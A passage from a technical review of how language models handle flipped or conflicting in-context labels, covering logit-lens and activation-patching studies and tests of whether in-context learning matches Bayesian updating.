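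Even so, the comparison shows that the examples were enough to teach a model the flipped mapping, at least when its weights could be updated. It cannot show whether prompting had reached a limit, because the prompts contained at most 100 demonstrations.

Both forms of fine-tuning improved markedly when Bornschein and colleagues added to every training example, and again at test time, a warning that all answers were flipped. This does not contradict Kossen and colleagues' finding that the benefit of instructions fades, because the fine-tuned models had been trained with the warning.

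### Category frequencies are a different problem

Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026) argue in *Categorical Prior Lock-in* that in-context learning cannot update a model's pretrained preferences among categories. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B to invent credit card transactions that resembled a real dataset. The prompts described the fields and contained zero, one, five or ten real records.

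For each field, they compared the frequencies in 10,000 generated records with those in the real data. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they share no categories.

| Field | Qwen, no records | Qwen, ten records | Mistral, no records | Mistral, ten records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
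| Occupation | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| US state | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Type of purchase | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The evidence for a lock-in comes mainly from occupation, which has 494 categories. But ten records can show at most ten of them, and even the most common occupation accounts for only 0.75% of the data. If the same ten examples were used to generate every record, a model that used only the occupations in them would have a distance of at least 0.925. The observed distances are not far above that. Pelusi and colleagues acknowledge that ten examples are too few to convey the frequencies of several hundred occupations, yet they say the failure holds regardless of the number of examples.

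Rare events raise the same difficulty. The prompted models failed to reproduce rare classes, but only 0.58% of the real transactions are fraudulent, so ten records drawn at random would include at least one fraudulent record about 6% of the time.

The examples did change the models' preferences in the other fields. The frequencies of US states moved much closer to the real ones. The gender frequencies moved further from the real ones, but this was still a change from the models' original frequencies.

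Pelusi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of additional weights. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the real data reduced Qwen's distance for occupation to 0.16 and Mistral's to 0.59. Unlike in the Navigate comparison, the models saw far more examples in fine-tuning than in the prompt, so we can't separate the effect of changing the weights from that of seeing more data.

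A more basic difference is that generating occupations in the right proportions requires the model to learn how common each category is, whereas following flipped labels requires it to connect each input with a different label. The labels can remain equally common. A model could match every frequency in the transaction data and still call a favourable review "positive" after a hundred flipped demonstrations, or it could reverse its labels perfectly and still generate far too many teachers. Both tasks involve a preference from pretraining, but only the flipped-label test sets a demonstrated mapping against a pretrained one.

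## Is the pretrained meaning still active inside a model that follows the prompt?

When a model labels a favourable review "negative" after seeing examples with flipped labels, its confidence alone can't show whether its tendency to answer "positive" has disappeared or been outweighed, so researchers have examined the model's internal states while it processes the prompt.

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, a final step converts the totals into probabilities for the next word.

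One method, the logit lens, applies that final step to the running total at an intermediate layer. For example, if "positive" scores higher than "negative" after layer 10 but lower at the end, the layers after 10 must have changed the prediction.

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another and measures how the output changes. For example, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* changed a query to a sentence of the opposite class, then copied the outputs of just two attention heads from the changed run into the original one. This reproduced 40% of the effect that changing the query had on the answer.

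Both methods can mislead. The lens shows which answer the model would give if it stopped at a given layer, but not whether later layers use that information. Patching shows that the patched state is enough to change the answer, but that state may contain more information than the experimenter meant to test.

### Late layers copy misleading labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the logit lens to track predictions across the layers of models prompted with flipped labels. They tested eight pretrained models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, and three instruction-tuned ones, on 14 classification datasets with up to 40 demonstrations. On tasks with more than two labels, they rotated the labels instead of swapping them.

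At early layers, accuracy against the usual labels was about the same whether the demonstrations were correct or flipped. The two accuracies then separated sharply, which in GPT-J happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with flipped ones, so with flipped labels GPT-J gave better answers when stopped early than when run in full.

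Halawi and colleagues removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16 to find which components were responsible. The table shows average accuracy against the usual labels. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, unlike attention heads.

| Removed after layer 16 | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Feed-forward layers | 65.8% | 38.0% |
| Attention heads | 64.5% | 47.6% |
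| Both | 64.0% | 47.7% |

Removing the late attention heads had almost the same effect as removing the entire late layers. Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that attend to the labels of demonstrations from the same class as the query. Zeroing the outputs of the five strongest heads, chosen on a toy dataset, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and flipped labels by an average of 38.9% over the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads had little effect. The five heads also raised the score of the flipped label far more than that of the correct one, so they were copying the labels in the demonstrations.

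Late copying explains only part of the drop in score caused by flipped labels. With everything after layer 16 removed, GPT-J still scored 16 points lower with flipped labels than with correct ones, compared with 28 points in the full model. More than half of the gap therefore existed by layer 16. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late attention heads did not help.

Halawi and colleagues also replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and repeated the lens readings. Stopping early gave better-than-chance accuracy with the real words but not with the letters. If the model had simply learned new names for the two kinds of film review, the choice of names should not have mattered. The middle layers must therefore have favoured the usual word for each review even though the prompt contradicted it.

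This is good evidence that the old mapping can remain active partway through a model. It is weaker evidence about models that fully follow the prompt, because GPT-J's average of 37.4% covers tasks with different numbers of classes and doesn't show how often the model gave the flipped answer.

### A prompt with only one label

Liu tested a more extreme case by giving one-sided prompts to six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. When all eight labels were "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs such as "barks, fetches sticks" was 12% or less, compared with 51–86% when the prompt had equal numbers of both labels. Accuracy also collapsed with sentiment, temperature and size. Min and colleagues had found random labels nearly harmless, but random labels usually include both words.

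The model gives both animals the same answer, so it has not learned to swap the labels, which would mean calling dogs "cat" and cats "dog". Liu notes that descriptions of cats are trivially correct when every label is "cat". The model's answer also depended heavily on where a corrective demonstration appeared. A single one just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same one at the start of the prompt changed nothing.

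Liu concludes that the model treats the demonstrated labels as the complete list of permitted answers. The evidence is the test with nonsense labels, which Liu drew from five words. Together these words received 42–67% of the probability, roughly 8–13% each, while "dog" received almost none. The model favored the demonstrated words even though the demonstrations did not all use the same one.

The old meaning may still be active even though "dog" has a tiny probability. In a four-animal version of the task, three models gave the right animal a probability of 0.2% or less before they saw any demonstrations, probably because nothing in the prompt indicated that an animal's name should come next. Yet they ranked the right animal first among the four 80–95% of the time. The nonsense labels may therefore have failed to raise the probability of "dog" rather than lowered it, and the model could still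 have ranked "dog" above "cat".

Liu used patching to locate the collapse in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers. For each test item, Liu copied the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 from a run with balanced labels into the run with identical labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% in the balanced run. On average, patching these layers recovered 98.4% of the gap (95% confidence interval 84–112%). The mean recovery across all 560 combinations of three layers was only 18%.

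But recovery here means a return to a modest baseline, since Pythia-1B labelled only 56% of dog descriptions correctly with balanced labels in the main comparison. The patch also doesn't show what the model had computed before the collapse. The copied state comes from a run that gives "dog" a much higher probability, so copying it can transfer that answer, and the patch could work just as well even if the run with identical labels had never identified the animal.

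### Did the model work out the right answer first?

Liu claims that the model computed the right answer and that later layers then overrode it. The evidence is a logit-lens reading of Llama 3.2 1B, in which the right answer is present at layers 9 to 11 and gone by layer 14. With balanced labels, accuracy was also close to 100% in those layers but ended at 49%.

These scores cover only descriptions of dogs, and Liu counted a prediction as correct whenever "dog" was more probable than "cat". If the middle layers favoured "dog" for every input, they would score 100% without containing any information about the animal. Liu had a good reason to leave out descriptions of cats at the final layer, where their automatically correct answers would have hidden the collapse, but the claim needs their middle-layer scores for comparison.

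The results with balanced labels make it more plausible that the middle layers lean towards "dog" whatever the animal is. Those demonstrations favour neither word, yet accuracy still falls from about 100% to 49%. If the middle layers lean towards "dog", a later shift towards an even split between the two words would be enough to explain the fall. If they had instead identified the animal, the later layers would have had to turn half of the right answers into wrong ones, even without a misleading prompt.

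The paper's appendices don't settle the question. Liu ran the reverse experiment, with "dog" on every demonstration and cats as test items, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 10%. But those figures are for the final answers of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and no appendix gives middle-layer readings for cats. Liu argues that using the same lens for both prompts controls for systematic bias. That makes the difference between the two curves more reliable, but the claim of a hidden right answer rests on the 100% reading they share, which a bias common to both could still produce.

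Measuring accuracy on cat descriptions at layers 9 to 11 would answer the question. Accuracy near 100% would show that the model distinguished the animals, and accuracy near 0% that it favored "dog" throughout. Liu's argument that this pattern contradicts Bayesian accounts depends on this missing measurement.

The readings by Halawi and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem. On two-class tasks, they compared each label's probability with its median over the dataset, so a constant bias towards one label would give 50% accuracy.

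### When "doctor" means "forest"

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measures the influence of an old meaning by redefining familiar words. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must give a word related to "doctor". The answer should be "forest" under this definition, but the familiar meaning suggests "hospital". In the control prompt, the glossary gives the same definition to a vague word such as "class". The two possible answers stay the same, so any difference between the prompts in the model's preference for one answer over the other should come from the redefined word's usual associations.

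With "class", the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B gave "forest" log odds of 16.78 over "hospital". With "doctor", the log odds were 8.03. The model followed the definition in both cases, and even with "doctor", "forest" was about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". But the familiar meaning of "doctor" still lowered the log odds by 8.75, an effect that accuracy would have missed.

The example is unusually strong. Wang tested 11 versions of models from four families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 176 redefinitions in four prompt formats. The average loss of log odds ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 across the 11 versions. It tended to be smaller in larger and instruction-tuned models after Wang controlled for other differences.

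These averages measure interference, not how often the models followed the definition. Vague words might also be easier to redefine for reasons other than their weak associations.

Wang therefore checked whether interference was larger where the old association was stronger. For example, Wang asked each model for a word related to "doctor", without giving it any definition, and measured how strongly it preferred "hospital" to "forest". The last column of the table shows how much interference rose for each additional unit of that preference, in log odds.

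| Kind of redefinition | Example | Average interference | Rise per unit of prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | 3.97 | 0.20 |
| Another sense or entity | "jaguar" means "car" | 2.66 | 0.15 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | 2.54 | 0.19 |
| Antonym | "small" means "big" | 1.16 | 0.03 |

The first three relations are statistically clear, and they support the explanation that pretrained associations cause at least part of the interference. But they are far weaker than they would be if the old association kept its full weight. An association of strength 10 would then reduce support for the new meaning by 10, whereas at the rate for arbitrary redefinitions it reduces it by only 2. The definition may reduce the weight of the old association to about a fifth, although noise in the measured strength of the association would also make the relation look weaker.

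For antonyms the slope is too small to distinguish from zero, so the size of the interference didn't depend detectably on the strength of the prior. This matters because telling a model that "small" means "big" is the closest of the four to flipping a label. Some interference remained on average, but in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B the average effect was slightly negative. One possible reason is that the antonym prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word instead of "a word related to" it, though Wang notes that an experiment would have to vary this wording separately to test this.

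Wang's patching experiment covered five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and used only antonym items that had shown interference. Wang copied internal states from the control run at three words: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the word in the later question. Patching all three restored 92% to 106% of the lost log odds. In four of the models, the patch lowered the familiar answer's score by 3.1 to 5.6 and changed the new answer's score by less than 2. This suggests that the conflict had mainly added support for the familiar answer, though scores can also all shift by the same amount without changing any probability.

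To follow a redefinition, a model has to associate the word with its new meaning as well as suppress the old one. When Wang replaced the state at the new meaning with one from a different item, the score of the familiar answer fell even further. But the score of the correct answer fell more, by at least 7.7 in every model, so the balance moved back towards the old meaning.

### Where the model settles a conflict

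*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) examines a conflict between two rules that both come from the prompt, so it doesn't test pretrained meanings. In one task, models had to infer which operation "?" stands for from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and all but one of the examples followed the same rule. The study shows where models deal with competing rules.

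The odd demonstration lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points across the tasks and four models, and it still lowered accuracy when seven other demonstrations contradicted it. When it changed a right answer from Qwen3-4B to a wrong one on the operator task, the wrong answer followed the odd rule 81% of the time, compared with about 50% if the model had picked one of the two wrong operations at random.

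Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states to detect whether an operation appeared in the demonstrations. The classifiers detected both the majority rule and the odd one by the early to middle layers. Under the logit lens, however, neither rule had much probability until the late layers, where both rose together. In one example, the last layer favored the majority rule without eliminating the odd one, giving them probabilities of 39% and 22%. Without the odd demonstration, the probabilities were 53% and 0%.

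Different attention heads seem to matter at each stage. One group, mostly in early and middle layers, attends disproportionately to certain demonstrations and is strongly affected if those are the odd ones. Another group, mostly in late layers, supports the majority rule much less when an odd demonstration appears. Removing five to ten heads from either group improved performance by up to about 11% in relative terms, but by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B.

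Jiao and colleagues also explain why they did not use patching to find the late group. Copying clean states into the heads that first detect the odd demonstration removes the conflict before later heads can resolve it. The answer improves, so the patched heads appear to resolve conflicts when they only detect them. The three layers that Liu patched could likewise be resolving the conflict or only detecting it.

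### Separating the demonstrations from the meaning of the words

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters use demonstrations with arbitrary labels. At each label, the model stores the label's identity together with the class of the sentence before it. At the query, attention heads in later layers attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them.

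They confirmed this by changing the sentence in one demonstration while keeping its label. A sentence of the opposite class lowered the log odds of the right answer by 2.87, while a different sentence of the same class changed them by only 0.08. If the process is the same with flipped labels, the model still has to recognise that a review is favourable in order to retrieve "negative" for it. The demonstrations then have to overcome the model's habit of calling such a review "positive" rather than its judgement that the review is favourable.

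To measure that habit, the researchers used the class names as labels, with 12 demonstrations, and split the log odds into a demonstration part and a meaning part, as they did for the four model sizes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two by subtraction.

| Model | Log odds with correct labels | Demonstration part | Meaning part | Log odds with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
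| Qwen3-4B | 5.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The two parts nearly cancel under flipped labels. Qwen and Llama slightly favor the demonstrated answer, even though the meaning of the words contributes more than 2 in the opposite direction.

The split is valid only if demonstrations count equally whichever labels they have, and the results with arbitrary labels suggest that they don't. With arbitrary labels, the log odds should equal the demonstration part, between 2.7 and 2.9, but they were roughly 1.6 to 1.8, only about a third of the log odds with correct labels. The researchers also found many attention heads that help retrieve labels when the labels are meaningful words but barely matter otherwise. If these heads help correct labels more than flipped ones, the calculation overstates the separate effect of meaning.

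Removing components gives evidence independent of the calculation. When the researchers removed all feed-forward layers except certain late ones, the log odds fell by 3.8 with meaningful labels but only 1.1 with arbitrary symbols. Much of the influence of meaning therefore seems to lie outside the attention heads that retrieve demonstrated labels. The researchers conclude that the prior enters in the late layers, but they left the main late feed-forward layers in place, so earlier ones must contribute too. This would fit Halawi and colleagues' finding that the usual meaning is already visible in a model's middle layers.

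The models also contain attention heads that counteract the most recent label. Across four sizes of one model family, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, these heads limited the influence of word meaning more strongly in the models that followed flipped labels more. Larger models may therefore reverse their answers partly because they limit the influence of the pretrained meaning more effectively, though four models from one family can establish only a correlation.

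## Do the results fit Bayesian updating?

A language model that follows flipped labels but is still influenced by their usual meanings behaves somewhat like a person weighing new evidence against an old belief. According to one of the most influential theories of in-context learning, the model is implicitly doing Bayesian inference. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that a model learns in pretraining to infer what kind of document it is reading, and that demonstrations work because the model makes the same kind of inference about a prompt.

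Xie and colleagues use the example of a short biography, which usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Suppose a prompt gives Albert Einstein's nationality as German and Mahatma Gandhi's as Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. A model that recognises the pattern of a biography can answer "Polish" without a separate mechanism for learning from examples. Xie and colleagues call such a pattern a latent concept. In a labelling task, the competing concepts include the usual label mapping and the flipped one.

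### Prediction as a weighted average

A Bayesian learner does not have to settle on one mapping. It makes a prediction with every mapping it considers possible and averages the results, giving more weight to mappings that explain the demonstrations better. If $h$ is a mapping, $D$ the demonstrations, $x$ a new input and $y$ a label, then

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid D)$$

Bayes' rule supplies the weights. If the demonstrations are independent of one another once the mapping is fixed,

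$$p(h \mid D) \propto p(h) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, h)$$

Here $p(h)$ is the prior probability of mapping $h$, and each factor in the product is the probability of one demonstration's label under that mapping. The prior is now a distribution over mappings, and the model's initial preference for "positive" on a favourable review follows from it.

Dividing the weight of the true mapping $h^*$ by the weight of a rival and taking logarithms gives

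$$\ln\frac{p(h^* \mid D)}{p(h \mid D)} = \ln\frac{p(h^*)}{p(h)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, h^*)}{p(y_i \mid x_i, h)}$$

The prior contributes a fixed amount, while the sum grows with every informative demonstration. Even a mapping with prior odds of one to a million against its rival starts only 13.8 behind on this scale. If it is the true mapping and each demonstration adds 0.5 on average, it becomes more probable than its rival after 28 demonstrations. The only exception is a mapping with a prior probability of zero, which no number of demonstrations can make more probable because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

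Xie and colleagues proved a similar result for a harder case, in which the prompt is improbable text. Ordinary documents rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps distort the inference. The model still infers the right concept if each demonstration provides more evidence for it than the distortion can cancel. The proof also assumes that the pretraining distribution includes the right concept and the language model fits this distribution exactly.

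The theorem provides limited information about flipped labels. It concerns only which label is most probable, so a model could reverse every answer with low confidence and still satisfy it. It also implies that two models that fit the pretraining distribution equally well should draw the same inferences, whatever their size. Yet when Xie and colleagues trained models on a small artificial dataset, larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. They describe this as an open question beyond their theory.

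### Usual, random or flipped?

An example with three hypotheses shows what Bayesian updating predicts for flipped labels. The learner begins with a probability of 0.98 that the labels follow the usual mapping, 0.0199 that they are random, and 0.0001 that they are flipped. Under both the usual and flipped mappings, 5% of labels depart from the mapping. A flipped demonstration therefore has probability 0.05 under the usual mapping, 0.5 under random labels, and 0.95 under the flipped mapping.

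After two flipped demonstrations, the unnormalised weights are $0.98 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00245$ for the usual mapping, $0.0199 \times 0.5^2 = 0.00498$ for random labels, and $0.0001 \times 0.95^2 = 0.00009$ for the flipped mapping. Dividing each by their total gives the second row of the table. The last column averages the three predictions for a new review.

| Flipped demonstrations | Usual mapping | Random labels | Flipped mapping | Probability of the flipped answer |
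|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 8 | below 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 16 | below 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.95 |

The learner first assigns most probability to the usual mapping, then for a while to random labels, and only later to the flipped mapping. Without the random-label hypothesis, the probability of the flipped answer would jump from 0.42 after three demonstrations to 0.89 after four. Including that hypothesis slows the change because it explains flipped labels moderately well. Each demonstration raises the log odds of the flipped mapping by $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ relative to the usual mapping, but by only $\ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64$ relative to random labels.

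A stage near even odds is therefore compatible with Bayesian updating. Kumar's results on film reviews could come from such a stage, since accuracy was close to 50% after eight flipped demonstrations and still changing. The prior would also have to favour the usual label more strongly for some reviews than for others, because a learner that gave the flipped label a probability of 0.53 on every review would choose it every time.

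The same learner also partly explains why random labels hurt confidence more than accuracy. With 16 randomly labelled demonstrations, it gives the usual answer a probability between 0.49 and 0.52 in about nine prompts out of ten. But the usual answer remains slightly more likely unless at least ten of the 16 labels are wrong, so the learner is still right 77% of the time. Its average log likelihood falls by about 0.6, somewhat more than the 0.41 to 0.51 that Kossen and colleagues measured for LLaMa-2 on film reviews.

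The three hypotheses cannot produce a permanent gap in confidence. After 16 demonstrations, the learner is almost as sure of a flipped label as of a correct one. The difference in log odds between the two conditions is 5.5 with no demonstrations, 2.1 with eight, and 0.06 with 16. If the plateau that Kossen and colleagues inferred from prompts of limited length is permanent, the Bayesian account needs a further assumption.

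A prior of zero for the flipped mapping would produce a plateau, but it would be too low. The learner would treat the labels as random and keep giving the flipped label a probability of 0.5, whereas large models predict flipped labels well above chance. A less extreme possibility is that the model has a hypothesis for unreliable flipping but none for consistent flipping. If its nearest hypothesis allows 20% mistakes, it can never give the flipped label a probability above 0.8, however many consistent demonstrations the prompt contains. Its entropy would then stay about 0.30 higher than with correct labels, within the range of 0.17 to 0.52 measured for LLaMa-2 on film reviews.

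This explanation accounts for the plateau only if the model can learn a low error rate for familiar mappings but not for unfamiliar ones. Otherwise, a learner that is also uncertain about the error rate should become more confident, because the flipped demonstrations contain no mistakes.

### When each demonstration counts for less

Bigelow and colleagues derived the equation they fitted to model behaviour from Bayes' rule, with one adjustment. They start with two concepts, a target behaviour and its absence. Each demonstration that contradicts a concept counts against it by the same amount, so $N$ consistent demonstrations should provide evidence proportional to $N$.

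Earlier experiments had found that a model's log probabilities follow a power law in the length of the prompt, with diminishing returns. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a discount of $N^{-\alpha}$, which turns $N$ into $N^{1-\alpha}$. Adding the prior $b$ gives the equation used earlier:

$$\text{log odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The equation above is the final one in their paper, without its term for activation steering. An intermediate formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would mean that more demonstrations make the demonstrated answer less likely.

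The discount can affect the tipping point as much as the prior does. With $b = -6$ and $\gamma = 1$, the model reaches its tipping point after 6 demonstrations if $\alpha = 0$ and after 36 if $\alpha = 0.5$. In the second case, the first demonstration adds 1 to the log odds and the thirty-sixth adds only 0.08. A late tipping point alone therefore does not show whether the model has a strong prior or accumulates evidence slowly.

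Most of the support for the equation comes from experiments with personas. Bigelow and colleagues used sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a model would say a given statement, and gave the model example answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Across five personas, the equation's predictions for held-out steering strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. The equation also predicted how many demonstrations the model needed before it adopted the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

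Whether discounted evidence is still Bayesian depends on where the discount comes from. Statisticians sometimes raise the likelihood to a fixed power below 1, which gives a fractional posterior. With a power of one half, the model in the example would need 12 demonstrations instead of 6. But a discount of $N^{-0.5}$ also reduces the weight of earlier demonstrations as new ones are added. Each demonstration counts for one half after four demonstrations and one quarter after 16. Bayes' rule does not justify this for independent demonstrations, although discounting can be reasonable when examples may repeat one another.

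Diminishing returns from added demonstrations also do not prove that the model discounts evidence. In the three-hypothesis example, the log odds of the flipped answer rise by 1.09 per demonstration over the first two, 0.34 over the next two, and about 0.2 over the four after that. This learner follows Bayes' rule exactly, and its gains shrink only because it also considers a third hypothesis. Averaging over reviews that switch to the flipped answer at different points has a similar effect, and Bigelow and colleagues note that their equation fits averages better than raw responses.

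The two Bayesian models predict different effects of the prior in long prompts. Bigelow and colleagues treat the probability of the demonstrated answer as the probability of the concept. The offset $b$ then never fades, and the gap in log odds between correct and flipped labels stays constant if both gain evidence equally fast. In the three-hypothesis example, the gap disappears because each mapping has its own error rate, and the winning mapping's error rate limits the learner's confidence. So a Bayesian account can predict either a constant effect of the prior or behavior that looks like complete replacement.

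### Does the order of the demonstrations matter?

When demonstrations are independent draws from one task, they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses exchangeability to test the Bayesian account without knowing a model's prior. The test relies on the martingale property, which requires a learner's predictions to stay the same on average when it adds data it has generated to the prompt.

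They illustrate it with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company asks a language model to invent the missing patients one at a time. Since no new information arrives, the model's prediction for the hundredth patient, averaged over many invented continuations, should equal its prediction for the fifty-first:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

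For example, suppose 7 of 10 patients have recovered. A learner that began by considering every recovery rate equally likely gives the next patient a probability of 8/12. If it invents a recovery, its next prediction rises to 9/13, and if it invents a failure, the prediction falls to 8/13. The average is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{9}{13} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{8}{13} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

which is where it started. A model that gave its latest invention too much weight might move to 0.75 or 0.60 instead. Its average would drift up to 0.70, although it had learned nothing.

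Falck and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral on artificial data. Most models, given 50 coin tosses in the prompt, stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner when they continued the sequence for 25 tosses, though GPT-4 often did not. More models drifted out of that range over 100 tosses. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short texts about symptoms and diagnoses.

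In another test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly with more data than a Bayesian learner's would. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The long runs are the weakest part of this evidence because small errors add up. If a model had a 1% chance of error at each step, it would make at least one error in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and 63% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues recognise this problem, so they put more weight on short runs and remove outliers. Accumulated error explains the failures on short runs with other kinds of data less well.

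Still, the test can only exclude Bayesian learners that assume order is irrelevant. A language model's successive predictions always multiply to give a single probability distribution over whole sequences, so a model that drifts still obeys the laws of probability but does not treat the data as independent draws. Xie and colleagues also treat the examples in a prompt as dependent on one another under the pretraining distribution, and the models they trained were sensitive to order.

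Kossen and colleagues directly tested the effect of demonstration order by changing the label mapping within the prompt in three ways. The first put $N$ demonstrations with the usual labels before $N$ with flipped labels, the second reversed this order, and the third alternated the two kinds. After $2N$ demonstrations, every model had seen $N$ of each kind, so a learner that counted every demonstration equally would make the same predictions in all three cases.

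The predictions differed for almost every combination of task and model. They leaned towards whichever labels came last, flipped or usual, and began to shift as soon as the mapping changed. The researchers averaged over 500 repetitions and used combinations in which the model could learn the flipped labels well, so neither noise nor a general inability to learn flipped labels explains the result. Order also mattered in Liu's experiment, where one corrective demonstration helped just before the query but had no effect at the start.

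A Bayesian learner would favour recent labels if its model allowed for changes in the mapping. For example, it might assign a 5% chance to a switch after every demonstration, in addition to the 5% chance that a label is wrong. After a long run of correct labels, it would give the flipped mapping a probability of 0.05 for the next demonstration. One flipped demonstration would raise this to 0.51, two to 0.91, and three to 0.95. If the learner instead assumed a fixed mapping, it would need as many flipped demonstrations as it had seen correct ones just to return to its prior.

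Giving more weight to recent examples would also limit how much a long prompt can teach, which offers another explanation for the plateau. Suppose each demonstration counts for 90% as much as the one after it. However long the prompt, the total evidence can then never exceed the equivalent of

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10$$

demonstrations. In the three-hypothesis example, ten demonstrations' worth of evidence gives a probability of 0.84 for a flipped answer and 0.95 for a correct one. The entropy gap would settle at about 0.24. Kossen and colleagues report the order effect and the plateau as separate departures from ideal learning, but the first could cause the second. Measuring how quickly old demonstrations lose their influence, then using that rate to predict the height of the plateau, would test this.

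### Can nonsense labels refute the account?

Liu argues that models' responses to nonsense labels count against Bayesian accounts. The demonstrations in that experiment did not consistently pair any animal with any nonsense word, yet the models stopped giving the sensible answer. This would be a problem for Bayesian accounts if the only hypotheses were different ways of matching animals to their names. But a learner can also have hypotheses about which words may serve as labels.

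Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with a one-in-a-thousand probability that the labels come from an arbitrary list rather than being animal names, and that a nonsense label is 100 times as probable if they come from the list. After two nonsense labels, the odds are ten to one in favour of the arbitrary list. The learner should then expect another word from the list, even though it doesn't know which one goes with a dog. This leaves almost no probability for "dog", as Liu found.

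The models still gave much of their probability to words outside the list. A Bayesian learner that had seen only a few labels would also give some probability to new ones. The result is compatible with Bayes' rule but does little to confirm it, because anyone can add a suitable hypothesis after seeing the data.

A better experiment would fix the hypotheses in advance and vary the labels in the demonstrations. A Bayesian learner should predict a new label if every demonstration uses a different nonsense word, and one of the same two words if those two keep recurring. A model that simply copied recent labels should not show this difference.

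### Models with a known prior

Nobody can write down the prior that a large language model acquired from its training text, so researchers train small transformers on artificial tasks instead. They choose how often each task appears and can calculate the ideal Bayesian prediction exactly.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a model's expected squared error into two parts. One is its distance from the ideal Bayesian prediction, which better training can reduce. The other is the uncertainty that even an ideal learner would have about the task, which only more examples can reduce. When there are several types of task, part of that uncertainty concerns which type the prompt contains. Their upper bound on this part includes the term

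$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\, e^{-Dn/2}$$

where $\pi$ is the prior probability of the true type, $n$ is the number of examples, and $D$ is the least average evidence that an example provides against a wrong type. A second term does not involve the true type's prior and also shrinks exponentially. Making a rare type a hundred times rarer adds only about $9.2/D$ examples to the number needed for the same bound. The theorem requires every type to have a prior above zero.

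They also trained a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression problems. Its errors closely followed those of the ideal Bayesian learner and, after a few examples, approached those of a learner given the problem type from the start.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) made a more demanding comparison. They trained transformers with up to 26 million parameters on random sequences and calculated in advance what a Bayesian predictor would do in unfamiliar situations. One model was trained only on coins with a 20% or 80% chance of producing a 1, and another on coins of every bias. When both predicted tosses of the 20% and 80% coins, the first model's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors differed by 2.290 bits.

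Feder and Urbanke's test with permuted symbols is the closest of these to a flipped mapping. In training, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values, which changed independently of each other from one symbol to the next. They then permuted the symbols so that no combination of two independent processes could fully explain a sequence. A Bayesian predictor with the old family of hypotheses cannot recover from this, however long the sequence. In the harder version, they calculated that its extra loss would approach 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the predictor's loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.

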